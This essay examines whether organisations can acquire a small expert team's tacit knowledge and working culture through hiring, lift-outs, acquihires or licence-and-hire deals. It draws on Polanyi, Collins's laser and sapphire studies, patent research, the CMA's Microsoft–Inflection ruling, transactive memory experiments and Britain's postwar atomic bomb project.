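# Can organisations acquire the working culture of small elite teams by hiring or buying them?

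## What tacit knowledge and working culture are

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. A group's working culture is the set of habits, standards and assumptions by which its members decide what good work is and how to behave. Philosophers and sociologists have mostly studied tacit knowledge, while psychologists and management scholars have mostly studied working culture. Both matter to an organisation that wants to match a small expert group. It can read everything the group has published, copy the group's tools, and still be unable to do what the group does, so an obvious remedy is to acquire the group's people.

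Employers in many trades have tried to acquire know-how or culture by recruiting individuals or buying whole firms. In 2025 and 2026, computer chip makers committed billions of dollars to deals that brought them teams of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and engineers. AI developers have also recruited safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. Whether employers get what they want this way depends partly on what they are seeking, because "know-how" and "culture" are loose names for several different things.

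### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy in mid-career, gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but cannot say how they do it. The police can help a witness assemble a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, but she still cannot say how she matches those pictures to the face she remembers.

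Polanyi explained this by how attention works. A person recognising a face relies on its features but attends to the face as a whole. If she turns her attention to the features, she may lose sight of the whole face, much as a pianist stumbles when he starts to watch his fingers.

Researchers rely on tacit knowledge too. Suppose a junior researcher has trained a program to classify images, and it gets 98% of the test images right where earlier programs managed about 80%. The write-up is in order, but an experienced colleague looks at the graph for a few seconds and says that it is too clean. Asked why, she points out that accuracy improved as much on the hardest images as on the easy ones. She was suspicious before she noticed this, however, and it does not fully explain her suspicion. They search the data and find that copies of the test images had slipped into the training set, so the program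 had in effect been given the answers.

After that day the group can write down a rule: look for duplicates between training and test data. One piece of tacit knowledge has become explicit. What the colleague cannot write down is how she knew that this graph needed a second look and last month's did not. "Distrust good results" will not do, since it would condemn every real discovery. (Her hunch might also have been wrong. A feeling of this sort counts as knowledge only if it has a decent record, and the feeling itself is no guide to the record.)

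Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science who early in his career studied physicists trying to build lasers, thought Polanyi's single label covered too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it stays tacit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge stays tacit because of how people happen to deal with one another. They keep secrets, do not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, or have never noticed that one of their steps matters. For example, the members of a laboratory might always discard the first ten minutes of readings, because their instrument drifts while it warms up, but never mention this in print because they all know it. Somebody could write down any one item of this kind, but nobody could write down all of them, because there are too many and the people who know them do not know which ones a reader lacks.

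*Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that a rider stays up by steering along a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of lean, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but no one learns to ride from this rule. Collins argued in *Bicycling on the Moon* (2007) that people can't use the rule only because their brains and muscles are too slow. In weak enough gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could consult the rule and follow it. Scientists can therefore describe somatic knowledge in principle, and an engineer might build a machine from the description, but a human learner would still have to practise.

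Riding in traffic requires what Collins called *collective* tacit knowledge, which exists in a community's shared practice and which people learn only by taking part in it. A cyclist has to judge whether a driver's glance means "go ahead", and the meaning of that glance differs between cities and changes over the years. A researcher has to judge how much evidence her field currently expects for a surprising claim, or what a particular colleague means by "interesting". Collins held that nobody knows how to write this knowledge down, because any set of rules would need further rules for applying it in cases its writers had not foreseen. People acquire it as they acquire a native language, and their knowledge gradually goes out of date if they are cut off from the community.

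Not everyone accepts that a community can know things in this way. The philosopher Stephen Turner argued in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) that a shared practice consists only of individuals' habits, which each person picks up separately and which are similar enough for them to work together. The dispute affects what a buyer could hope to acquire. In Collins's view, each member draws on something that no member owns. If Turner is right, everything that a group knows is in its members, though some of their habits may be useful only when they are together.

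### Working culture

Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the most widely used account of organisational culture. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) distinguishes three levels. The surface level consists of visible practices, which Schein called artefacts. These include anything a visitor can see or hear, from the seating plan to the way people talk in meetings. The second level consists of stated values, the reasons and ideals that members give when asked. The deepest level consists of underlying assumptions, beliefs so settled that members no longer notice them as beliefs and would find the alternative slightly absurd.

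A research group of six people might try to disprove its own findings before publishing them. A visitor would see the practice. Two weeks before a paper goes out, its author gives the data and code to a colleague, who spends those two weeks trying to show that the result is wrong. The group keeps a shared file of past attempts, both successful and unsuccessful. When asked why they do this, the members say they would rather find a mistake themselves than read about it later. That is their stated value, and most research groups would endorse it.

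The assumptions are harder to discover. One is that a new finding is probably wrong until somebody competent has tried hard to refute it. Another is that an attack on a result is not an attack on its author. A third, which members are unlikely to mention, is that an author loses no standing when a colleague's objection undoes three months of work. In Schein's account, such assumptions begin as somebody's proposal, often the founder's, for dealing with a problem. The group repeats the proposal when it works, and if it succeeds often enough, after some years the members teach it to newcomers as simply the way research is done.

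Schein warned that outsiders can easily observe artefacts but also easily misread them. Another laboratory could schedule the same two weeks and still have a different culture. If its staff assumed that a failed result would hurt the author at the next pay review, the appointed critic would probably criticise the work gently.

Scholars of organisations would call the two-week exercise a routine, meaning a repeated pattern of joint work that nobody designs anew each time. It is only part of the group's culture. Culture and tacit knowledge overlap heavily at the level of assumptions, but they differ in two ways. Knowledge has to be right, or at least to work, whereas a group can have a strong culture and know rather little, because its members may agree completely on a foolish way to behave. Some of a culture is also explicit, such as the stated values that companies print on posters.

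A company of ten thousand people seldom shares a single set of assumptions, though six people in one room may well do so. Schein wrote about the friction between the subcultures of engineers, executives and the people who run daily operations. A team that joins a large company therefore first encounters the culture of one part of it.

### Skill, habit and value

To work out what moves with a person, it is more useful to distinguish between her skills, habits and values than between the levels of a group's culture. A skill is something she can do, a habit is something she does without deciding to each time, and a value is something she thinks worth doing. The best sign that she holds a value is her willingness to give up other things for it.

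In the group of six, each member has all of these. She can find the flaw in an analysis, looks for it every time, and wants it found even when it sinks her own paper. Elsewhere, people may have only some of them. A brilliant critic may have the skill but lack the habit, finding the errors in other people's work but never checking his own because there is always a deadline. Someone else goes through every check on the list but misses the error that is not on it. A student fresh from a good course may care intensely about getting things right but not yet know how.

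The hardest case to detect is a researcher who has the skill and the habit but not the value. For years she has tested her findings hard because her supervisor asked about it every Friday, and to others she looked just like a colleague who would have done it unasked. In a new job where no one asks, she may carry on for a while and then stop, or she may keep finding flaws but not report the inconvenient ones.

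An employer also learns about a person's skill, habits and values at different speeds. A well-designed test can reveal a good deal about skill in an afternoon, but habits take weeks of working alongside someone to see. Values show mainly when acting on them requires a sacrifice, which may not happen for years in a comfortable job. Skill and values don't always go together in safety research either. A person may know exactly how to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour and not care whether the results delay its release, while someone who cares very much about the delay may be unable to run the test.

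### Four ways to buy

An organisation, here called the host, can try to acquire tacit knowledge and working culture in several ways, which differ in how much of their old surroundings people leave behind.

The simplest case is the single hire. One person changes employer and brings her knowledge and skills, while her colleagues, tools and unpublished records stay behind. In a team hire, also called a lift-out, the host recruits several colleagues together from one employer. Because they still work together, they keep some of their ways of dividing work and arguing. Their old employer continues to exist, usually resents the move, and keeps its software, data and name.

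In an acquihire, the host buys a whole company mainly to obtain its staff. It then owns everything the company owned, and the old employer is no longer an independent firm. Whether staff were the main reason for a purchase can be a matter of judgement. In September 2026, for example, the chipmaker AMD agreed to pay about $8.2 billion in shares for World Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024 that builds AI models to generate and simulate interactive three-dimensional scenes. AMD's announcement led with the staff, saying the purchase would bring in "a world-class team of researchers and model experts", whose knowledge of how AI models were changing would help the company plan its hardware. However, AMD did not call the deal an acquihire, and it was buying more than staff. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the deal as a source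 of important technology for robots and self-driving cars.

Public statements suggest that AMD is keeping the World Labs team together. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, became AMD's chief scientist and reports directly to its chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs (2026) said that her colleagues Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would continue to lead the team with her. It also said that the two companies had been working together since the previous year on running World Labs' models on AMD's chips, so the staff on each side were not strangers. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported that the team would continue its own model research and also work alongside AMD's engineers. These statements leave open how far AMD will take integration, the merging of a bought team into the host's structure, reporting lines and procedures.

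AMD issued 14,978,322 new shares to the owners of World Labs, a number based on AMD's average share price over the ten trading days before the deal closed. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) cited a financial site that estimated the shares were worth about $8.0 billion and reported that the deal closed on 13 November. Oreskovic noted that the companies said the team would join AMD but did not say how many employees that meant.

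The remaining route is the licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer hires a company's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Such deals, also called reverse acquihires, avoid the antitrust scrutiny that often comes with an acquisition, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Nvidia has reportedly made one with Poolside, a start-up that builds AI systems for writing software. According to Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026), Nvidia would pay $6 billion to license Poolside's model-building software and hire 109 of its staff. Poolside told its investors that this was not an acquisition.

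Those terms come from a letter to Poolside's investors, which the technology newsletter Newcomer reported first. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, relaying a further report, said Nvidia would make offers to the 109, who had worked on Poolside's open-source model, Laguna. Bloomberg's sources put the number at more than 100. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside*, they also said that Nvidia would invest another $1 billion in Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, and that Poolside would remain an independent company. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. The headcount is a reported number of job offers, so it doesn't show how many people accepted. Dividing $6 billion by 109 would not give a price per person,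 because the sum also pays for the software licence.

Deals of this type can take different groups of staff from a company. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license the designs of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and to hire its chief executive, its president and other staff. One of Groq's investors valued the transaction at $20 billion. In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, the United States senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) objected that the agreement appeared to be designed to avoid antitrust regulators. Asianet Newsable reported that most of Groq's workforce would join Nvidia too. At Poolside, by contrast, Nvidia's reported offers went to the people who had made one particular model, and anyone who accepted would leave colleagues behind at a company that was still in business.

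## The view that culture goes where its people go

The simplest view is that the members of a small group carry its way of working with them. Their knowledge, habits and concerns are their own, so an organisation that employs them acquires these too. *Learning from Those Who Left* (2013) describes this as a well-established position in research on job mobility, in which people who change employers are "repositories of skills, routines and knowledge". Some of the best evidence for it comes from Collins's early work on lasers, where physicists who relied on written instructions failed.

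### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. These lasers work by passing an electrical discharge evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it, so that each pulse ended before an arc could form. This was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It stayed secret for two years, and most British physicists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970.

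In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five were university departments. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique on.

The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. There was plenty to read, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The early articles were part of the reason, since their writers mainly wanted to show that they had got there first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contained enough to prove you had done it but "never enough to enable anyone else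 to do it".

The laboratories that succeeded in copying the laser had all been in contact with one that already had a working model. Collins counted twelve such links. Four involved somebody going to work elsewhere for a time, for example on a fellowship or a student placement, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. In every case the people who passed on the skill had built the laser themselves. Physicists described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. Two failures in a footnote are weak evidence, but they suggest that an organisation should favour hiring the people who did the work over those who managed it or wrote about it.

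Contact with a builder did not guarantee success. Laboratories often sent people to see a working laser, failed to reproduce it, and had to telephone or go back. Some hosts answered questions but volunteered nothing, because they were competing for the same grants and discoveries. The builders themselves also often did not know which features mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be accurate to a very fine tolerance, which one team found impossible to achieve. Yet another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

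Collins gave a clearer example many years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser takes its pulse from a large capacitor, a component that stores electric charge and releases it quickly. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead from it to the top electrode. The laser would not work, because such a long lead has too much inductance, the tendency to resist sudden changes in current. The diagram doesn't show how long the lead should be, only what it connects. Physicists who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal framework holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

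A visitor could copy the framework and get the laser working without ever learning that inductance was the problem. Much of the case for hiring is that an experienced person's methods solve problems nobody has identified, and an organisation that hires the person gets those solutions too. But the length of the lead was only what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge. Once somebody noticed that it mattered, they could explain it in a single sentence, so an employer that had hired someone for knowing it would soon lose its advantage.

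Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument, a new field in which the skill lay in building a visible object. Most of the links also did not require anyone to change jobs, which is a problem for the hiring view. The study is strong evidence for spending time with people who have the skill, and employing them is one way to arrange that.

### The sapphire measurements

Everyone trying to build a TEA laser knew it could be done, but *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) described a case in which many of the people who needed a skill were not sure it existed.

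Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made from a material that rings for a very long time when struck, because such a material adds less noise to the signal. They measure this property by the quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got beyond about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and others wondered whether the Russians had better crystals.

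In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins called Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks suspending it in twenty different ways without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

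The Glasgow group did not give up on the Russians at that point, as an outsider might well have, because they had stood beside Checkhov at the apparatus. When he said a change would make the reading worse, they tried it and it did. He came back the next summer with another crystal, and after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so he had the skill himself and could take it elsewhere.

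Much of what Checkhov taught them was small and practical. To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. The thread must drain as little of the crystal's energy as possible. The Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire, but Checkhov used fine Chinese silk and a much shorter length of it. He also did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, so he could do more of them. The thread needed a trace of grease, which he sometimes supplied by drawing the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Nobody could state the right amount, but one of the Glasgow physicists learned to judge it from the band of grease on the crystal.

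Collins mentioned an Australian group that reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, so personal contact was not the only way to do it. Where contact did work, the two sides already had much in common. Collins saw no sign that the Glasgow physicists had needed to learn anything as deep as a new scientific language, since they and the Russians shared one. Checkhov kept his job in Moscow throughout, and a few weeks of working together were enough. That may encourage an employer who plans to keep somebody for years, but it also raises the question of whether a long visit would be sufficient.

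### Learning by hiring

Companies that hire people permanently have left a different kind of record, in their patents. A patent names its inventors and cites the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can follow an engineer from one firm to another and see how her new employer uses her knowledge. They call gaining knowledge this way "learning by hiring".

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who had left American firms for firms in other countries. These moves were more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer was less tied to building on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was distant from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. A large company that hires an elite team to change how it does its main business, where its staff already have settled ways of working,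 is therefore attempting the transfer in the conditions that Song and colleagues found least favourable.

A firm may also gain from a recruit's ideas without anyone else there learning much. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) estimated how much more firms used an inventor's earlier inventions after hiring her. Because a patent's citations might have risen anyway, they paired each of the recruit's earlier patents with a similar one and compared how the citation rates of the two changed after the move. Use of the recruits' inventions rose by about 219% on average, and almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier ideas.

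Suppose a firm would have cited an inventor's old patents 100 times if it had never hired her. At the average rate, it would cite them about 319 times after hiring her, and a little under half of the extra 219 citations would come from her own new patents. All 219 count as a gain if the firm only wanted her ideas put to use, but if it wanted its other engineers to learn from her, only the citations from their patents count. Even those citations show only that the other engineers use her inventions, not that they think as she does.

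Routines are harder to trace than inventions because nobody cites them. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Phillips (2002) studied them indirectly by drawing up family trees of law firms. He used an annual directory to identify 513 partnerships that had operated in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996. Lawyers who had recently worked at another local firm founded 137 of them. In their first six years, these 137 firms were less likely to fail than firms whose founders had no such experience.

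Firms founded by former name partners (partners whose names are part of the firm's name) most closely resembled their founders' old firms, both in the kinds of law they practised and in the number of junior lawyers per partner. They also had the lowest risk of failure.

Clients and contacts could explain a good part of this, since senior lawyers take those with them too. Phillips never observed the firms' routines directly, but he reasoned that if founders brought mainly clients and contacts, a new firm should do better with founders from two old firms than from one. If they brought different routines, they would have to settle whose to follow. Firms with more than one parent failed more often, but there were only 19 of them and the estimate was statistically weak. Phillips also found that coming from a large firm helped founders who had been junior there but not former name partners. He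 had predicted this because senior people are the most attached to a big firm's procedures, which a small firm may be better off without. Founders whose old firm had recently failed were also more likely to fail, so founders may bring bad practices with them as readily as good ones.

A founder has one large advantage over a recruit, because a new organisation has no existing staff with other habits. The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had the same advantage. Phillips's lawyers are good evidence that people can take a way of working out of an organisation, but their case doesn't show what happens when people join an organisation whose staff already have their own way of working.

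### Whether values travel too

All these studies measure ideas and procedures. A patent citation shows that somebody used an invention, and the number of junior lawyers per partner shows how a firm divides its work. Neither measures the values that people in the firm would make sacrifices for. A sceptic can accept every result so far and still maintain that a team's values, which may be what the host most wants, do not come with the team. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, made the related complaint that earlier researchers studying learning by hiring had not asked whether the type of knowledge a firm sought affected how much it could learn.

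A defender of the hiring view can reply that in skilled work people often learn values and procedures together. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had mainly learned patience from Checkhov. Before, if several runs in one morning had given the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would carry on for days, altering the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. The Glasgow physicists picked up this technique by sitting next to him. It is also a standard for deciding when one is entitled to believe something, and keeping to it takes time.

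The defender can add that values depend less on other people than routines do. Researchers need a willing colleague for the two-week exercise in which someone tries to demolish a result, but they can refuse on their own to publish a result they doubt, although this may take courage. If routines that need several people can survive a change of employer, values that one person can hold alone should survive it more easily. Stephen Turner's account of practices, in which nothing exists beyond the habits of individuals, supports the same conclusion.

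I expect this reply to persuade most people about standards of evidence, but fewer about anything that costs the employer money. Checkhov's patience took many mornings, but everyone in the room wanted the same thing, and no one was waiting to sell the crystal. Neither he nor the Glasgow group had to choose between the standard and their employers' interests. The view also assumes that the person already held the value, unlike the researcher who tested her findings only because her supervisor asked.

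### Microsoft and Inflection

In 2024 a regulator had to decide whether a team's shared know-how was something one company could take over from another. That March, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built the chatbot Pi, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo put the price of this early licence-and-hire deal at about $650 million.

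The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. British law defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, and a collection of loose assets is unlikely to qualify. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) therefore examined whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market. If it had, the CMA also had to consider whether the extra benefit came from Inflection having used the people and assets together.

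Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people from Inflection. The employees who joined had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, and the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting. Some employees had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. Inflection still owned its products and could do what it liked with them, while the people who had moved were working on Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant.

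The CMA disagreed, holding that the core team, with its collective know-how, counted as an enterprise even without the licence. It reasoned that because AI products go out of date so quickly, the people who develop them are the core of the business. If Microsoft had assembled the same resources from several places, it would not have had a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start on its products at once. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to do much harm. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously considered an acquihire of this kind in practice.

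Buyers have a commercial reason to share the CMA's view, even if they tell regulators otherwise. Segye Ilbo explained that a company that recruits researchers one at a time has to spend time dividing up the work and agreeing on methods, whereas a team that has already built a product together brings along much of its way of cooperating. The newspaper gave the example of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion to license some of Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and its core researchers.

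The ruling is decent evidence that a team can be worth more than its members hired separately, but much weaker evidence that a culture lasts. The CMA was deciding a question of competition law less than six months after the deal, and it looked for continuity in Inflection's business activities. It did not need to find out whether the team would still be working in its own way two years later. The "priorities" it mentioned were those of people developing products, which may have little to do with their values.

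### What the view predicts

If culture goes where its people go, people should keep to their old standards in a new job, even when nobody checks. The more members of a group an organisation hires, the more of the group's culture it should get. If it hired all six members of the research group described earlier, they would still try to disprove one another's results before publication. A member hired alone would still try to disprove her own results out of habit, but would have no trained colleague to do it for her.

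On this view, the old employer should suffer in proportion to the culture that leaves. Phillips found something like this among law firms. A firm's risk of failure rose more than fourfold when some of its lawyers left to found a new practice, then declined over the following years. The new employer should also expect to acquire the team's faults. A team that is careful about evidence but bad at finishing work should still be both after it moves.

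The view would be hard to defend if a team moved together, stayed together and kept doing the same kind of work, but after two years checked its results no more carefully than the rest of its new organisation did.

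## The view that culture belongs to the group and is lost in the move

The Glasgow physicist who repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford could use his skill without the people who had taught it to him. But much of what an expert group does takes several people who are used to one another. On a rival view, this joint know-how belongs to the group as a whole, and so does much of the group's culture. Someone who leaves takes only her own part, which may be of little use without the others.

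### Routines as memory

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave this view its best-known form in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They thought that a company keeps some of its knowledge of how to do its work in files and manuals, but most of it in routines. They wrote that organisations "remember by doing". Staff keep up a way of working mainly by using it, as people keep up a foreign language by speaking it.

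In this account, an employee has to know when to do each of her tasks as well as how, and she learns when from her colleagues' signals, many of them unintended. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-built car is a signal to fit the next part. Even written instructions use words such as "promptly" or "too hot" in a local sense that a newcomer cannot look up. On a building site, a worker on the ground makes the hand signal for "down a little more" and the crane operator lowers the hook. Neither the signal nor the operator's ability to read it is of any use without the other.

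A group can do its work without anyone, even a manager, being able to describe how it all fits together. Each member knows her own job and the signals relevant to it. A buyer could therefore interview every member, and hire the cleverest, without meeting anyone who knows how the group works as a whole.

Nelson and Winter granted that most of an organisation's information is in its members' heads, and that there is "substantial truth" in reducing its knowledge to theirs. But they argued that what one member remembers is useful only in its context. That context includes files, equipment and, above all, what the other members remember. Shared experience has fitted the members' memories together. Even Stephen Turner, who sees a shared practice as only a collection of individual habits, could accept most of this.

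Routines also limit conflict between an organisation's members, who want different things. Nelson and Winter described a settled routine as a truce with mostly unwritten terms. In the research group of six, the two-week attempt to disprove each result depends on such a truce. Authors accept the delay because everyone else does and because the head of the group doesn't hold the lost weeks against them. A recruit who remembers these terms perfectly still can't enforce them at a new employer that never agreed to them.

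The theory applies only loosely to an elite research team. Its authors had in mind large organisations that produce much the same thing year after year, and said that it did not fit research and development laboratories neatly. In a group of six, one experienced member may well know nearly everything about how the group works.

Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, applied similar reasoning to hiring. They argued that if only individual employees held a firm's knowledge, the firm could change what it was able to do simply by changing its staff. Because hiring new workers does not by itself give a firm new skills, they concluded that some of its knowledge must lie in the regular ways its members cooperate, including their knowledge of who knows what and how to organise a research team.

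The argument is weaker than it looks, because a firm's abilities might survive steady staff turnover even if the knowledge is individual, as long as the firm keeps recruiting similar people and training them in the same habits. Hiring also changes some things quickly. Singh and Agrawal found that firms made far more use of an inventor's earlier ideas after recruiting her, but they measured the use of inventions, not how people worked together.

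Foss (1996), in *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm*, objected to the claim that a theory of organisational knowledge could also explain why firms exist. This matters to a buyer because, if people can cooperate in the same way without a common employer, their know-how may belong to the group rather than the company, and the group might take it elsewhere.

### A review with one member missing

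Suppose that the group of six also reviews every paper in draft. Ruth sends the author forty comments, as she always does. The author skims most of them but stops at "I got lost here", because when Ruth gets lost there is usually a gap in the argument. Hanna thinks the sample is too small, but she thinks this of every sample, so the author makes a note and moves on. Owen seldom comments, so when he asks to see the raw data, the author takes it seriously and cancels her plans for the afternoon.

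None of this is in the written procedure, which requires only that everyone comment and that the author reply. An outsider who read all the messages would probably take Ruth for the most formidable reviewer and Owen for the least interested.

Then another organisation hires Owen. The group can replace him with someone who is as good at spotting bad data, or perhaps better. But when his successor asks to see the raw data, the author sends the file and thinks no more about it, because she has not yet learned what it means when he asks. The others relied on Owen to check the raw data for so long that they no longer look at it themselves, and they haven't noticed. Reviewers make as many comments as before, but errors that Owen would have caught now get published.

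Owen is worse off too. At his new employer he reads a draft, feels the familiar unease and asks for the raw data. His colleagues send it with a friendly note and publish on Friday. He is as skilled, careful and conscientious as before, but nobody there knows that he asks for data when he doubts a result. His old colleagues know this, but their knowledge is no longer useful to anyone. He can learn to say outright that he thinks a result is wrong, but he will have to make several correct objections before his doubts count for as much as they used to.

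### Transactive memory

Psychologists call part of what went missing *transactive memory*, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Daniel Wegner, who introduced the idea, was especially interested in couples. One partner might remember when the car insurance runs out, while the other remembers the relatives' birthdays. Because each knows what to leave to the other, the couple can draw on more than either could remember alone.

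Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether this helps people at work. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-sex groups of three. People trained in a group kept the same partners, while those trained individually joined new groups. Each group had to recall the procedure and then build a radio.

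The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. To find out why, Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups at work. They looked for three signs of transactive memory: members remembering different parts of the job, working together smoothly, and trusting one another's knowledge of radios. These signs accounted for most of the benefit of training together.

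Groups that trained together might have done better because people learn better in a group, or because they are more comfortable with people they have already met. In a follow-up published in 1996, Moreland, Argote and a colleague trained some people in groups and then shuffled them into new groups before the test. Others trained individually and then did a team-building exercise with their future partners. Neither arrangement worked as well as keeping trained groups together. The shuffled people were in much the same position as Owen. They had learned and practised building a radio with others, but did not know what their new partners were good at.

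These small groups had a simple task and had trained together only once. Colleagues of ten years know far more about one another, so they could lose more by separating. But the shuffled people had to work with new partners immediately, whereas a recruit has months to get to know new colleagues. Lewis and Herndon (2011) reviewed the research that followed and found that groups with better transactive memory consistently performed better, in both workplaces and laboratories. Success may explain some of the link in workplaces, since successful teams probably stay together longer and have more time to learn who knows what.

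### Britain's bomb

After the Second World War, Britain tried to reproduce the work of a very large group with the help of a few of its former members. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this case in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

Part of the evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had well-established physics, past test results and computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs only approximated an explosion and they relied on their own judgement to fill the gap. One designer tried to write that judgement down in a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right training in physics needed about five years to become useful.

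The designers' judgement was partly collective. Younger designers took their calculations to senior colleagues who had been through many tests, and others reviewed every design extensively before it went into production. The interviewees had a motive for stressing experience, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and their case was stronger if computers could not replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but reported that even the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

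The British case provides evidence independent of what designers said about themselves. More than twenty British scientists had worked during the war at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and some had central roles. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946. When Britain started its own project the next year, the team decided to copy the American design its members knew. They had left the written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs remembered the most because he had been passing the details to the Soviet Union. The team could list the bomb's components and explain its principle very clearly.

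The copy took five years, longer than the original. The first plans, in 1944, were for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to work on both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, with more than 1,000 of them on the weapon. The Los Alamos veterans had worked in many of the laboratory's divisions, but not on everything. They often knew what a finished component should be like but not how to make it. None, for instance, knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in America. Some of the problems lasted until the final months. The bomb that Britain tested in October 1952 was meant to be a copy, but Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article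 about their research, that its design differed significantly from the original.

The delay was partly due to causes other than missing know-how. Britain had fewer resources for producing the nuclear material, and other parts of government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore warned that how long such a project takes is a poor measure of how hard the design was. The Soviet team, which had a detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs but nobody who had worked on it, finished in about four years. Stalin gave the project enormous priority, so the comparison with Britain is far from fair, but it offers no sign that having twenty veterans saved Britain much time.

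The case is weaker evidence against the view that know-how is in individuals. The technical staff of Los Alamos had grown to about 3,000, so the British veterans were roughly 1 per cent of it. Somebody there knew how to make the crucibles but had not come to Britain. The British may have lacked links between people, or they may simply have lacked the other 99 per cent of the staff. The history is good evidence that a few stars hired from a big organisation cannot be expected to rebuild it, but it is not evidence about a small team that moves as a whole.

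### Moving everyone

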